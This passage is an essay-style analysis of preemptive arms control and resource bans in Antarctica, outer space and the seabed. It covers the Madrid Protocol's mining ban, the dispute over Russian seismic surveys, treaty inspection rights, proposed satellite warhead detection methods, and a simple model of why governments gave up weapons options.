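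Britain thought Australia was making a mistake. In July 1989 a minister told Parliament in a written answer (Hansard, 1989) that the government still intended to ratify the convention and considered it the best protection for the Antarctic environment. The moratorium was due to last only until the convention's "timely entry into force," so rejecting the convention risked leaving mining neither regulated nor clearly forbidden. Australian ministers saw the same problem, and a government statement in PM Transcripts promised "major efforts to strengthen and prolong" the moratorium while they sought a wider environmental agreement.

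Opinion moved quickly towards the Australian position. In a speech in PM Transcripts, Hawke soon claimed strong support from Belgium, India, Italy and West Germany. In a 1990 law now in the US Code, the US Congress prohibited Americans from prospecting or mining in Antarctica and urged other countries to negotiate an indefinite ban. The consultative parties signed one in Madrid on 4 October 1991, less than two and a half years after Hawke's announcement.

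Governments could abandon six years of work on mining rules this quickly because commercial interest was weak. No company had a mine or a permit in Antarctica, and nobody had found a deposit known to be worth extracting. The rules were close to taking effect only in that the text was complete and most of the necessary governments had signed it. Britain and others still preferred regulation, and a profitable industry would have given them far more reason to hold out.

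### Articles 7 and 25 of the Madrid Protocol

The Madrid agreement is a protocol, a treaty that adds to an earlier one. Article 7 of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* reads in full: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." The article sets no end date and also covers prospecting, which CRAMRA would have permitted.

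The ban will continue after 2048 if no government acts to change it. Many people believe that it expires that year. *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*, an article by Tracey for the Australian government's Antarctic agency, lists this among common misconceptions, and the treaty states warned against it in a 2023 declaration in Helsinki. The date comes from Article 25, which changes the procedure for amending the Protocol 50 years after its entry into force on 14 January 1998.

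Until January 2048, governments can amend the Protocol only if every consultative party agrees. From then on, any one of those parties can call a conference to review it. During the Protocol's negotiation, the United States wanted the ban to be reversible, according to the South African news outlet Daily Maverick (2024). Lifting the ban through a review conference would take several steps.

Article 25 keeps the mining ban in Article 7 in place unless a binding legal regime for mining is in force. That regime must include an agreed way of deciding whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions, and it must protect the positions of all sides on territorial claims. To lift the ban, governments would in practice first have to negotiate something like CRAMRA again and include it in the amendment, rather than just delete Article 7.

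The conference could adopt the amendment only with a majority of the Protocol's parties, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. At least 20 of those states would therefore have to agree.

The amendment would then need ratification by three-quarters of the current consultative parties, or 22 of today's 29, and by all 26 of the 1991 group. Australia or France could therefore block mining after 2048 by declining to ratify, as they did in 1989. *Introducing the Protocol*, by the environmental coalition ASOC, calls this an extremely high bar.

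Article 25 offers a way around that veto. If an adopted amendment has not entered into force after three years, any party may give notice that it is leaving the Protocol, and the withdrawal takes effect two years later. If a conference adopted an amendment in 2048, nobody could leave by this route before 2053. A government could not use this route alone, because the conference would first have to approve the amendment with the support of those 20 states. But if most governments came to favor mining, a few opponents could not keep the others bound forever.

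### The Russian seismic surveys

Governments disagree about whether Russia is already breaking the ban. The Akademik Alexander Karpinsky, a ship belonging to a subsidiary of Rosgeo, Russia's state mineral exploration company, has surveyed the Antarctic seabed for decades. It fires compressed air into the water and records the echoes from layers of rock. Such data help geologists study how continents formed and oil companies decide where to drill.

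Russia carries out its surveys openly. A Russian paper for the treaty meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026 reported seismic work by the Karpinsky in 2024–25, in the Bellingshausen Sea and between the Amundsen and Ross seas. An expert quoted in the Daily Maverick's *Drunk Bond villain, no passport?* (2026) says the second area lies off the only part of Antarctica that no state claims. Rosgeo has also publicized an estimate that the basins it has surveyed could hold about 70 billion tons of oil and gas, which S&P Global gives as equivalent to 511 billion barrels. This is the basins' estimated potential, and does not mean that anyone has found that much.

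The legal dispute is about the purpose of Rosgeo's work. Rosgeo said in 2021 that it was doing only the scientific research that the Protocol allows, according to Walters (2025), in *Westminster moves to counter Russian ‘mining’ in Antarctica after Daily Maverick probe*. Some of its data have been used in scientific research. In 2025, researchers led by Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute used measurements made from the ship in 1994 to study the origin of an underwater plateau.

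The subsidiary's own reports describe a further aim. Its 2022 report cites a government decree that calls for an "information base" for assessing Antarctica's mineral potential. A 2017 report said the work would guarantee Russia a full part in any future development of Antarctic minerals.

These statements are the best evidence that the surveys are partly prospecting. CRAMRA defined prospecting as activity aimed at identifying areas for possible exploration and development, and the reports come close to describing that. But CRAMRA never entered into force, and the Protocol defines neither prospecting nor scientific research. The same survey can also serve both purposes. Whether Russia publishes the results is one practical test, because the Antarctic Treaty requires states to share scientific findings freely. Walters reports that the subsidiary stopped posting regular expedition reports after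 protests in Cape Town, where the ship used to stop.

The newspaper also alleges that the ship concealed its voyage. The Karpinsky's tracking signal placed it in the Baltic during the season when Russia says it was working in Antarctica. An Estonian official confirmed that an apparent visit to Tallinn in September 2024 was spoofing, the transmission of a false position. After reporters sent questions about the surveys, the ship appeared to move away at 97 knots, an impossible speed for such a vessel, according to Walters (2026), in *Hold my vodka*. The Estonian navy, however, told the newspaper in December 2025 that, according to its surveillance data, the ship had not left Russian waters since May 2024, which contradicts Russia's account to the treaty meeting. The false signals support the charge of concealment, but they do not show what the crew was looking for.

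Britain's government has been reluctant to accuse Russia of breaking the ban. In May 2024 Jane Rumble, the Foreign Office's head of polar affairs, told the UK Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee that there was no evidence of a breach and that Russia had given assurances multiple times. Walters searched the treaty's meeting records and found only one such assurance, from 2002. Rumble also said that extracting minerals would take different equipment from surveying, which is true but does not answer the charge of prospecting. The committee's report, *The UK and the Antarctic environment* (2025), concluded in a passage quoted by Walters that the nature and intent of the surveys "cast doubt on compliance" with the ban.

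Jim Risch, the chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, went further in February 2026 and called the surveys a violation, according to allAfrica's *US Senate Chair*. The United States had put the Karpinsky under energy sanctions in February 2024. Russia joined the other treaty states in reaffirming the mining ban in 2023.

If CRAMRA had entered into force, Russia could have prospected openly after giving notice. Under the Protocol, a survey's legality depends on whether it is research, but neither the text nor any ruling provides a test for deciding that.

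### The Moon Agreement

Governments also tried to settle the rules for mining on the Moon in advance, with much less success. The General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement in December 1979. Article 11 permits mining but, as Finnigan (2023) explains, places it under an international regime. The parties are to create that regime when mining is about to become feasible, and it must share the benefits fairly among them. The agreement is therefore closer to CRAMRA than to the Madrid Protocol, but unlike CRAMRA it left the rules for later.

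Only 17 states belong to the Moon Agreement, according to the United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, a status list from January 2025. None of them launches its own astronauts. Saudi Arabia left in January 2024, a year after giving notice, and was the first state to withdraw from a United Nations space treaty, according to McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*. Six months before giving notice, it had signed the Artemis Accords, a non-binding, American-led set of principles that accepts extracting resources in space. More than 70 countries have now signed the Accords.

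The rules for entry into force partly explain why the Moon Agreement turned out differently from the Antarctic agreements. CRAMRA needed ratification by every claimant and both superpowers, so one refusal was enough to block it. The Moon Agreement needed ratification by only five states, and any five would do. It has been in force since 1984 without binding the United States, Russia or China, the countries best able to mine the Moon. The Madrid Protocol took effect only after all 26 consultative parties had ratified it, more than six years after they signed, so it bound Russia, the United States and every claimant from the start.

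Joining the Moon Agreement also meant promising a share of future profits before knowing how large the profits or the shares would be. The Antarctic governments avoided arguing over shares because a ban on mining produces no profits to divide.

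## Rights of inspection in the three treaties

Experience under the three treaties suggests that large weapons programs are easy to detect in an empty place that other states can watch, because any installation there is suspicious. A single weapon hidden in an ordinary station or satellite is much harder to find, and only the Antarctic Treaty lets inspectors look inside without arranging a visit first.

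| | Antarctic Treaty, Article VII | Outer Space Treaty, Article XII | Seabed Treaty, Article III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may inspect | Observers from the 29 consultative parties | Any party, on a basis of reciprocity | Any party, alone, with another party's help or through the United Nations |
| Where | All of Antarctica, on the ground and from the air | Installations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but not satellites | Seabed activities beyond the 12-mile zone |
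| Notice | None required | Reasonable advance notice | None for observing from outside |
| After a suspected breach | Negotiation or arbitration; the International Court of Justice if all sides agree | No procedure for suspected weapons | Consultation, then further checks by agreement, then the UN Security Council |

### Antarctica: access at any time

Each consultative party to the Antarctic Treaty may appoint its own citizens as observers. It must tell the other consultative parties who the observers are, but not where they will go. Observers may enter any station and examine any equipment at any time, and may inspect ships and aircraft wherever they load or unload. The other 29 parties have no right to inspect, although observers may visit their stations.

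The United States insisted that each government be able to inspect alone, because it had found multinational inspections difficult during the Korean War. This account comes from *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, a paper for the Washington research institute CSIS by Muntean, who led an American inspection in 2020. Phleger told the Senate that inspections in Antarctica would also give the United States practical experience for later arms agreements.

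New Zealand carried out the first inspection in 1963, at the American stations at McMurdo and the South Pole. American observers followed in 1964, visiting several stations, including two Soviet ones. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told them to remember that every country active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative there. The United States published their findings and has published the results of its inspections ever since.

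Governments had carried out 60 inspections in Antarctica by early 2024, according to CSIS, the latest in February 2020. That count omits Australia's inspection of French facilities in December 2023, described in the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections*. In January 2026 American observers visited Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, bringing the total to at least 62. Counts differ, however. HSToday called the American inspection of 2020 the country's fifteenth, while Muntean credits the United States with 17 by then, more than any other country.

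Britain has carried out eight inspections but has visited 138 sites, the most of any country. Argentina and Chile have conducted all of theirs in the areas they claim. The Soviet Union opposed inspections everywhere and rarely used its right to inspect, but Russia joined the United States in two inspections in 2012. China has carried out two, in 1990 and 2015.

In 2020 Muntean's team visited an Italian station, a South Korean one and a Chinese one still under construction. They found no weapons or military equipment. Military personnel were present at the Italian and South Korean stations, but the treaty allows them if they are there for peaceful purposes. Australian observers went to six stations that season, including two Chinese sites and a Russian one, and found "a high level of compliance," according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections*.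 Both governments had reason to publicize a Chinese or Russian violation, so their favorable reports are some evidence of compliance.

The Americans gave the stations about 36 hours' warning in 2020 as a courtesy, to avoid disrupting work and to reduce the risk of a transport emergency. A station could hide documents or small arms in that time, but it could hardly hide a missile installation.

### Remoteness, cost and missing reports

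In Antarctica, distance limits inspection more than the law does. Australia used its own ice runway and several aircraft, including a large air force transport, for its 2020 inspections, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Australia conducts treaty inspection of Antarctic stations*. Countries without their own ships and aircraft may be unable to organize an inspection. The Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017) lists money, transport, language and observers' time among the obstacles that governments reported.

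As a result, observers very rarely visit some stations. Nobody inspected Russia's Molodezhnaya station on the ground between 1983 and 2020, although Australians flew over it in 2010. France's Dumont d'Urville station went without an inspection from 1995 to 2023. When governments reviewed the system in 2017, some stations had never been inspected. Australia argued then that inspectors should concentrate on major facilities, because many of the neglected stations were small and open only in summer.

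Governments are supposed to fill these gaps by reporting their expeditions, stations and military personnel in advance. But only 10 of the 29 consultative parties filed an annual report in each of the ten years before the 2023 treaty meeting, and China filed none between 2017 and 2022. Muntean notes that almost no government reports the military personnel and equipment it sends, although the treaty requires this. An inspector who finds soldiers at a station therefore often has no declaration to check against.

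If an inspection uncovered a violation, the observers could only report it. The treaty provides for settling disputes through negotiation and arbitration, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that a case can go to the International Court of Justice only if all parties to the dispute agree.

### The Moon and the Soviet safety argument

The Soviets defeated the American request for Antarctic-style access to the Moon by arguing that unannounced visits could be unsafe. The concern was reasonable, since people on the Moon would depend on sealed buildings and a limited supply of air. But requiring notice also gives a host time to hide things. According to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit*, the Americans accepted the requirement because they thought anyone who used safety as an excuse to avoid inspection would be easy to spot.

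Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty requires visitors to give reasonable notice so that the two sides can consult and take precautions. It opens installations only "on a basis of reciprocity," which suggests that a state could turn away visitors from a country that had refused its own. No state has yet built a base on the Moon, so nobody has used the article.

The Outer Space Treaty gives states no right to inspect each other's satellites. Neither superpower proposed one, and American negotiators had instructions to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement. Article X lets a state ask to observe another's launches, but the launching state has to agree.

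After the text of the Outer Space Treaty was settled, American officials argued that it left them free to approach a satellite and look at it. They reasoned that the treaty restricts only harmful interference with peaceful activities, and that a bomb in orbit would not be peaceful. A State Department legal adviser added in April 1967 that a state with strong reason to suspect a weapon could invoke its right of self-defense.

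### Why Washington gave up inspection in 1963

The Kennedy administration had already decided that it could do without inspectors in orbit. The officials who advised Kennedy in 1962 had objected to an uninspected ban, but many of them did not want inspection either. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) uses declassified records to explain why. Defense officials feared that foreign inspectors would learn about American spy satellites, which were run by an agency whose existence was still secret. The committee also thought that inspectors might miss a small warhead before launch and that the United States could not detect one in orbit.

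Kennedy overruled them because insisting on inspection would have meant no ban. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that Moscow had been "very wary" of inspection demands. Garthoff said the United States would make none, and Gromyko's public offer soon followed. It also helped that Resolution 1884 was not binding, so the United States had no duty to prove to anyone that the Soviets were honoring it.

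The administration relied on its ability to notice a large deployment, as Wiesner had argued in October 1963. American officials set out this reasoning more fully in 1966 and 1967, when they had to defend a binding treaty. They were very confident that they could detect a satellite when it was launched, and thought they could easily track one in low orbit. They admitted that a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify and that the Soviets could orbit a few without being caught. But they argued that a few bombs would not change the strategic balance, and that an attacker would need many bombs and a large supporting organization, which would be extremely difficult to conceal.

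The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty but disputed official confidence in verification, stating in September 1966 that the United States could not verify whether weapons of mass destruction were in orbit. The Air Force had planned a satellite inspector, Program 922, which might have carried detectors for nuclear material. It never flew, because the administration cut its funding as the costs of the Vietnam War grew. When asked whether its astronauts could inspect a satellite, NASA warned of booby traps.

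The argument about numbers was sound for bombs aimed at the Earth, because each superpower had hundreds of missiles and a handful of orbital warheads would have added little. It fails for a nuclear weapon designed to destroy satellites, which the United States now suspects Russia of developing. A single explosion would immediately affect about a fifth of low Earth orbit, according to *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026). A state that wants to guard against such an attack therefore has to be able to detect even one weapon.

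### Observing the seabed

Article III of the Seabed Treaty lets any party observe what other parties are doing on the seabed beyond the 12-mile zone, as long as it does not interfere. An observer may examine an installation from a ship or submersible but has no right to go inside. If the observer still has reasonable doubts, the two governments must consult. If consultation fails, the doubting government notifies the other parties, and those concerned cooperate on any further checks they agree to, which may include inspecting the installation. The owner can therefore prevent an inspection by not agreeing to it.

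If an object's owner is unknown, however, the state that finds it must first ask the other states in the region who owns it. If the owner still cannot be identified, the state may inspect the object after inviting those states to take part.

A government that still has serious doubts may take the matter to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto a decision. In April 2024, Russia vetoed a resolution reaffirming the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, and China abstained. The United States and Japan had proposed the resolution after the American claims about a Russian anti-satellite weapon. Before the vote, China and Russia had proposed widening the text to cover all weapons in space, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

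### How common unverified agreements are

Many arms agreements have weaker checks than these three treaties. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. They sorted the agreements into four categories: no oversight, consultation, self-reporting by states, and verification by an independent body. The largest category, with nearly 40 percent of the agreements, was no oversight. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

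The researchers produced these results at a two-day event in April 2026, and their categories are broad. None of the three treaties belongs in the top category, because none set up an independent inspectorate. Yet rival governments have inspected one another's Antarctic stations for six decades, which is much more than self-reporting. The categories also leave out national technical means, the only checks the United States relied on in orbit. Wan and colleagues are right that governments often choose to go without inspection, as Kennedy did, but the parties to a treaty without an independent inspectorate can still watch each other closely.

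### Detecting a warhead inside a satellite

Governments can already photograph a suspicious satellite, but a photograph does not show what is inside. Nuclear warheads give off neutrons, which a detector can pick up if it is close enough. Near the end of the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists tested this on a warhead aboard a Soviet cruiser. The Soviet detector, carried by a helicopter, registered neutrons from 76 meters away, according to Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026). Radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance, so at four kilometers the signal would have been nearly 2,800 times weaker. In orbit, natural radiation would also mask the signal.

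In *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons*, Danagoulian (2025) proposes using some of that natural radiation to strengthen the signal. The Earth's magnetic field traps fast protons in a belt around the planet. When these protons hit the uranium casing of a thermonuclear weapon, they knock many neutrons out of it. Most satellites consist largely of aluminum and lighter materials, which release very few. The proposed detector has two layers, and when a neutron strikes both, the inspector can tell roughly where it came from and disregard it if it rose from the atmosphere.

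In Danagoulian's simulations, a detector 30 centimeters square would register an average of five neutrons from the weapon in 7.2 days at four kilometers. The chance of registering none, and so missing the weapon, would be e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 percent. Ten such detectors at one kilometer would need about an hour. He chose four kilometers because a Russian satellite had passed that close to a commercial one in 2022 without causing a serious political crisis. The method therefore needs no permission from the satellite's owner.

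The method needs an orbit with enough protons, which are most plentiful about 1,800 to 3,700 kilometers above the equator. Many satellites fly far lower. Danagoulian modeled the orbit of Kosmos 2553, a Russian satellite at about 2,000 kilometers that American officials suspect of testing parts for a nuclear weapon. A positive result would be strong evidence but not proof, because lead and tungsten also release neutrons when protons hit them.

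The owner could also shield the weapon. Twenty centimeters of polyethylene would block so many neutrons that the inspector would need a detector about 1.6 by 1.7 meters to finish in a week, according to the supplement to the *Nature* version, *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with cosmic protons* (2026). Shielding would trap heat and might make the weapon less reliable, but nobody has worked out by how much.

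Huber addresses the harder problem of finding a warhead hidden among thousands of similar satellites. An inspecting spacecraft would aim a narrow beam of high-energy photons at each satellite in turn. The photons would split uranium or plutonium nuclei in a warhead, releasing neutrons. The explosive around the core would slow many of these neutrons, and an ordinary satellite gives off almost no such slow neutrons. The beam would add less than 1 percent to the radiation a satellite normally receives over five years.

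Huber tested the idea in simulations of Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, which had 7,852 satellites in steady operation in March 2026. Depending on the equipment, 20 to 70 inspecting spacecraft could check all of them within five years, with a 90 percent chance of finding a single warhead. Checking a random tenth would take 2 to 20 spacecraft, but would have only a 37 percent chance of catching a state that hid five warheads. The spacecraft would have to come close to each satellite and fire a beam at it, so Huber assumes that governments would first negotiate an agreement. The method also requires a powerful, fast-firing laser that can operate in space, which nobody has yet built.

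Porteous goes too far in arguing that the technical obstacles of the 1960s have disappeared and only political ones remain, since both methods exist only as simulations. Some of her proposals need little new technology. For example, governments could announce in advance which spacecraft carry nuclear reactors or radioactive power sources, so that inspectors do not mistake these for weapons. Secure World Foundation's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026), written with two other institutes, concludes that no single technique is likely to be enough. It recommends combining tracking data, radiation measurements, inspections and commercial sensors, without reopening the treaty.

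### Whether an empty place is easier to inspect

Orbit was almost empty when governments agreed to the ban. Porteous counts 24 satellites in 1962, so Wiesner had good reason to think that a few hundred new objects would raise an alarm. Huber counts 16,946 payloads today. Launching a few hundred satellites is now routine, and a state could disguise a weapon as one of them. The treaty gave its parties no right to look inside satellites, and any such right negotiated now would have to cover thousands of them.

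Antarctica has filled up much more slowly. Thirty countries ran 76 stations there in 2020, so a new building is no longer suspicious in itself. A missile base would still be easy to spot, but inspectors also have to judge telescopes and satellite ground stations that can serve both scientists and armed forces. Inspectors can see an antenna without learning who uses its data. Muntean wants the United States to pay more attention to such equipment.

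The deep seabed has few installations, so an object there may look suspicious, but a government must first find it underwater. In 1969 the Joint Chiefs doubted that the United States could reliably detect Soviet weapons there.

The Moon comes closest to the ideal of an empty place that everyone can watch. Before its astronauts landed there, NASA reported that cameras in lunar orbit could photograph any spot on the surface clearly enough to show objects about a foot across. A government could hardly build a weapons site there unseen. Once several countries have research bases on the Moon, however, photographs will not be enough to tell a laboratory from a weapons store, and inspectors will have to give notice before they visit.

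## Why giving up the options cost governments little

Governments could accept weak inspection rights because they did not expect to lose much if a rival cheated. Seven conditions help explain why the bans seemed to require them to give up little. The forbidden weapons promised little military value, and other weapons did the same job better. No armed service, contractor or budget depended on them yet. Neither superpower could be sure of winning a competition to build them. The treaties exempted the military activities that each side valued, few states could have built the weapons, and signing brought political credit. Not every condition held in all three places (Antarctica, space and the seabed), so comparing the cases helps show which conditions mattered.

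### Low military value and better substitutes

A bomb released from a satellite stays in orbit until a rocket slows it down. In 1958 Robert Buchheim of the Rand Corporation, a government-funded research institute, concluded that bringing a warhead straight down onto its target would take a prohibitive amount of propulsion. He wrote that the task became "entirely reasonable" if the warhead could descend over several thousand miles. Bombing from orbit was therefore possible, but ballistic missiles could already do the same job more easily.

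American advisers had dismissed the idea of attacking Earth from orbit before Eisenhower proposed a ban in 1960. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, a National Security Council report of 1955 said that a satellite would "always be a poor choice" for attacking targets on Earth. In March 1958 the president's science advisers told the public that such schemes would be "clumsy and ineffective," a phrase Gallagher and Steinbruner quote in *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*. In an estimate of December 1962, intelligence analysts expected orbital weapons to compare badly with intercontinental missiles until the end of the decade, because they would be less accurate, slower to react, less flexible in targeting and more vulnerable.

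Some of these officials had a reason to play the weapon down. The Eisenhower administration wanted other countries to get used to satellites passing overhead, so it could later fly reconnaissance satellites without a crisis. Talk of bombs in orbit would have made that harder. But the intelligence analysts of 1962, who were trying to warn their own government about Soviet plans, also rated the weapon poorly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed mainly about the future, since they expected orbital weapons to improve.

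A weapon can also work well and still add little to what a country already has. Missile submarines were the obvious substitute for fixed silos on the seabed, since they also hide under water but can move. Missiles in Antarctica would have threatened the southern continents, but the superpowers' main targets were in the Northern Hemisphere. China lacked a submarine force like those of the superpowers and long stayed out of the Seabed Treaty, which fits this pattern. But this is weak evidence, because China stayed out of most arms control agreements in those years.

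### No service or budget to defend the weapon

Some Air Force generals wanted bombs in orbit, and in 1958 Curtis LeMay and Donald Putt urged the Pentagon to start research immediately. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told the Air Force that it was "out of line" and forbade it to consider orbital bombing in its plans. The generals objected that the Soviet Union might explore the idea, but Quarles would not change his mind.

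Eisenhower permitted preliminary research on space weapons. Rand worked on them for two years, and an Air Force division in Los Angeles ran studies with titles such as "Earth Satellite Weapon System." Two Air Force engineers, Paul Bartlett and Relf Fenley, conceded that manned satellite bombers would cost more than aircraft or missiles, but argued that Americans could put the pyramids into orbit if they spent the same share of national income that the Egyptians had spent building them. These studies and articles created no factories, bases or squadrons, so no community or military command stood to lose its funding when Kennedy renounced the weapon.

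A well-known theory of war holds that firms and armed services with a stake in weapons push governments towards confrontation. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a journal article that compares the main reasons for limiting weapons, notes that critics see these interests as a response to existing conflicts between states rather than a cause of them. Either way, a ban should meet less resistance if it comes before governments have spent money on the weapons.

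The American record suggests that options were easier to give up when no agency was already using or planning to use them. The Atomic Energy Commission had no particular plans for nuclear explosions in Antarctica, which made it easier for diplomats to give them up. But the Navy was already using its seabed listening network, and the United States refused to bargain over it. The Soviet case fits less well, because Moscow accepted the 1963 ban even though Soviet design bureaus had been developing orbital missiles since March 1961. However, the ban did not cover development, so the engineers could continue their work.

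### Uncertainty about who would lead

A government confident of winning an arms race has less reason to call it off. In the early 1960s each superpower was behind in something it would have needed for a race in orbit. The State Department's 1963 planning report admitted that the United States had weaker space boosters, the rockets that lift heavy loads, than the Soviet Union, and expected it to catch up by the 1970s. In August 1960 the Soviet Union had put a 10,000-pound satellite carrying animals into orbit and brought it down within seven miles of its target. Putt, by then retired, took this as proof that Moscow could also deliver bombs. Yet in July 1961 Khrushchev told his nuclear scientists that the Soviet Union lagged behind the United States in testing weapons.

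The planning report mainly argued that competition in space would bring "new risks and costs" that both countries would be better off avoiding. It recommended continuing research on possible weapons in case the Soviet Union chose to compete.

The Joint Chiefs expected the United States to have the advantage on the seabed, but the United States still signed the treaty. Uncertainty about who would win made agreement easier in space, but governments could agree without that uncertainty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three motives for limiting weapons: disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival. Officials with different motives can support the same treaty, so they do not need to agree on who would have won.

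### Exemptions, the number of states and political credit

The seabed talks of 1969 come close to an experiment on how exemptions affect a government's willingness to accept a ban. Within a few months, the United States rejected a ban on all military activity on the seabed and accepted one limited to weapons of mass destruction. The value of seabed missiles and the balance of naval power changed little between March and September, so the main difference was what each government would be allowed to keep.

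In space, the United States' priority was reconnaissance satellites, which its policy counted as a peaceful use. Buono calls Soviet acceptance of these satellites "the biggest prize of all" for the United States. Gallagher and Steinbruner point out that the 1967 treaty then gave the United States a legal right to fly them over other countries without permission. Under the same treaty, it gave up a weapon it mostly did not want.

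Few governments had to agree, which also helped. In 1963 only the United States and the Soviet Union could put a nuclear warhead into orbit. Gallagher and Steinbruner find that the rules for space worked reasonably well while the superpowers had most of the capabilities, and that governments failed to keep the rules up to date as more countries became active in space. Uses of space were multiplying over the same period, so the growing number of countries cannot explain the whole failure. The superpowers also did not need every nuclear power to join, and they went ahead with the Seabed Treaty without France and China.

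Political credit is the easiest of the seven conditions to exaggerate. In 1960 Kennedy attacked the Republicans for having no concrete disarmament plan, and early in his presidency he remarked privately that disarmament was "really just a propaganda thing." Some of his officials hoped that a ban in space would encourage agreement on other weapons. Yet the Soviet Union turned down the idea in October 1962, when it could have claimed as much credit as it could a year later. After the Cuban missile crisis, both governments had more reason to show that they could cooperate, and the State Department revived the proposal in its plans for new talks. In the seabed negotiations, the United States put up with months of bad publicity rather than give up its sensors. The wish for credit seems to have affected when governments signed more than what they were willing to give up.

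### A simple model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody used it at the time. Two states are deciding whether to ban a weapon that may never work. Let q be the probability that it works, and a the probability that a given state would lead in it. A lead is worth v, being behind costs v, and competing costs c. If the weapon works, the state gains v with probability a and loses v with probability 1 − a, which averages to (2a − 1)v. Subtracting the cost of competing and multiplying by the chance that the weapon works gives the value of leaving the option open:

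q[(2a − 1)v − c]

A ban brings the state a political benefit b. The state signs if b is larger than the value of the open option.

Suppose a = 0.7, v = 10, c = 3 and b = 0.2. The expression in square brackets is then 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1. If the weapon has a one-in-ten chance of working (q = 0.1), the open option is worth 0.1 and the state signs. If the weapon is certain to work (q = 1), the option is worth 1 and the state refuses. The state changes its mind at q = 0.2, so a fairly small improvement in a weapon's chance of working can make a government unwilling to ban it.

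If each state has an even chance of leading (a = 0.5), the expected gain from a lead cancels the expected loss from being behind, and only the cost of competing remains. Each state is then better off with a ban if competing has any cost, even without political credit. With q = 1, each state would expect to lose 3 by competing. Without a ban, it would still compete, because a state that stayed out alone would fall behind and lose 10.

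The conditions that make a ban easy for governments to accept therefore also make it likely to prevent little. When q is 0.1, there is a 90% chance that the weapon would never have worked, in which case the ban prevents nothing. Good substitutes have a similar effect because they reduce v, leaving governments little reason to build the weapon even if it works. Exemptions make a ban easier to accept by allowing the activities that a government would miss most.

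However, two evenly matched states may readily ban a weapon that works and that both would otherwise have built, because each would expect to lose more than it gained by competing. A ban can therefore be easy to sign even when it prevents a real arms race. The disinterest explanation, that states banned only what they had no wish to build, does not cover this case. The planning report's warning about new risks and costs suggests that this reasoning was at least part of American thinking about space.

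The model leaves out cheating. Suppose the other state has a probability p of secretly building a working weapon under the ban and taking the lead. The ban is then worth b − qpv, or 0.2 − p when q is 0.1. Since the open option is worth 0.1, the state should refuse to sign if it thinks the chance of successful cheating is above 10 percent. The Joint Chiefs had roughly this fear about a secret Soviet program. American officials reduced the risk by watching for large deployments and continuing military research. In August 1963, two months before the General Assembly resolution, Kennedy gave top priority to an anti-satellite program that could be used against Soviet bombs in orbit.

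Several other simplifications matter. The model includes the cost of competition only if the weapon works, although governments pay for research before they know whether it will work. It treats q as fixed, but a ban may last for decades, and a poor weapon may improve in that time. Each state may also believe that it has a 70 percent chance of leading. They cannot both be right, but both would refuse to ban a weapon that was certain to work. The model also assumes that one side's gain is always the other's loss, so it cannot represent a weapon that would make both safer.

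### Schelling's objection

The economist and nuclear deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling thought that bombs in orbit might be such a weapon, and discussed them in a chapter of Goldsen's *Outer space in world politics* (1963). According to Buono, Schelling blamed the public outcry against them on "intellectual laziness," because people had not examined the weapons on their merits. He did not expect satellites to replace bombers, land missiles or submarines. But an attacker who hopes to escape retaliation has to destroy all of the victim's nuclear forces at once, and weapons in orbit would make this harder, so Khrushchev would be less sure of getting away with a surprise attack.

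Schelling also disliked treating space as a test of whether governments were serious about disarmament. People asked how the superpowers would ever agree to reduce their missiles if they could not agree to forgo space weapons that were expensive and difficult to build. He compared this to giving up smoking for one's health and then treating it as a test of resolve. Someone who did that might refuse to start again even after learning that smoking was healthy.

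Schelling's objection followed from his general view of arms control. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), an essay first published in 1960, he argued that each limit on weapons needs its own strategic analysis, and that such analysis quickly goes out of date. He wrote that governments might outlaw very accurate missile guidance because it helps an attacker, and then discover that mobile missiles needed it. Mobile missiles are hard to destroy in a surprise attack, so the ban would have removed a source of stability. This danger is greatest for a preemptive ban, because governments write it before anyone has experience with the weapon.

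Schelling considered the effect of adding satellites to existing forces. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency made the opposing case in a paper of 1 October 1963, based on what the other side would do next. It warned of a "multiplier effect", in which one country deploys a new weapon, its rival builds something to counter it, the first modifies the weapon to escape the countermeasure, and the rival adapts again. Bombs in orbit would have led to weapons for destroying satellites, and then to defenses against those weapons. A side that fell behind at any stage might fear that it could no longer retaliate. The agency called this a "grim game" and thought that neither country should start it.

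The agency's argument is stronger for the orbital weapons that people had in mind in 1963. Supporters of these weapons claimed that satellites would be hard to attack and would let a president wait before responding to an alarm. In his essay, Schelling favored forces with both qualities, but submarines were already better on both counts. Supporters also promised that a warhead could leave orbit and reach its target within minutes, which would have suited a surprise attack. *The Purposes of Arms Control* reports a broader criticism, that analysts cannot reliably sort weapons into stabilizing and destabilizing kinds. That makes it harder to show that a ban has forbidden either something useful or something dangerous.

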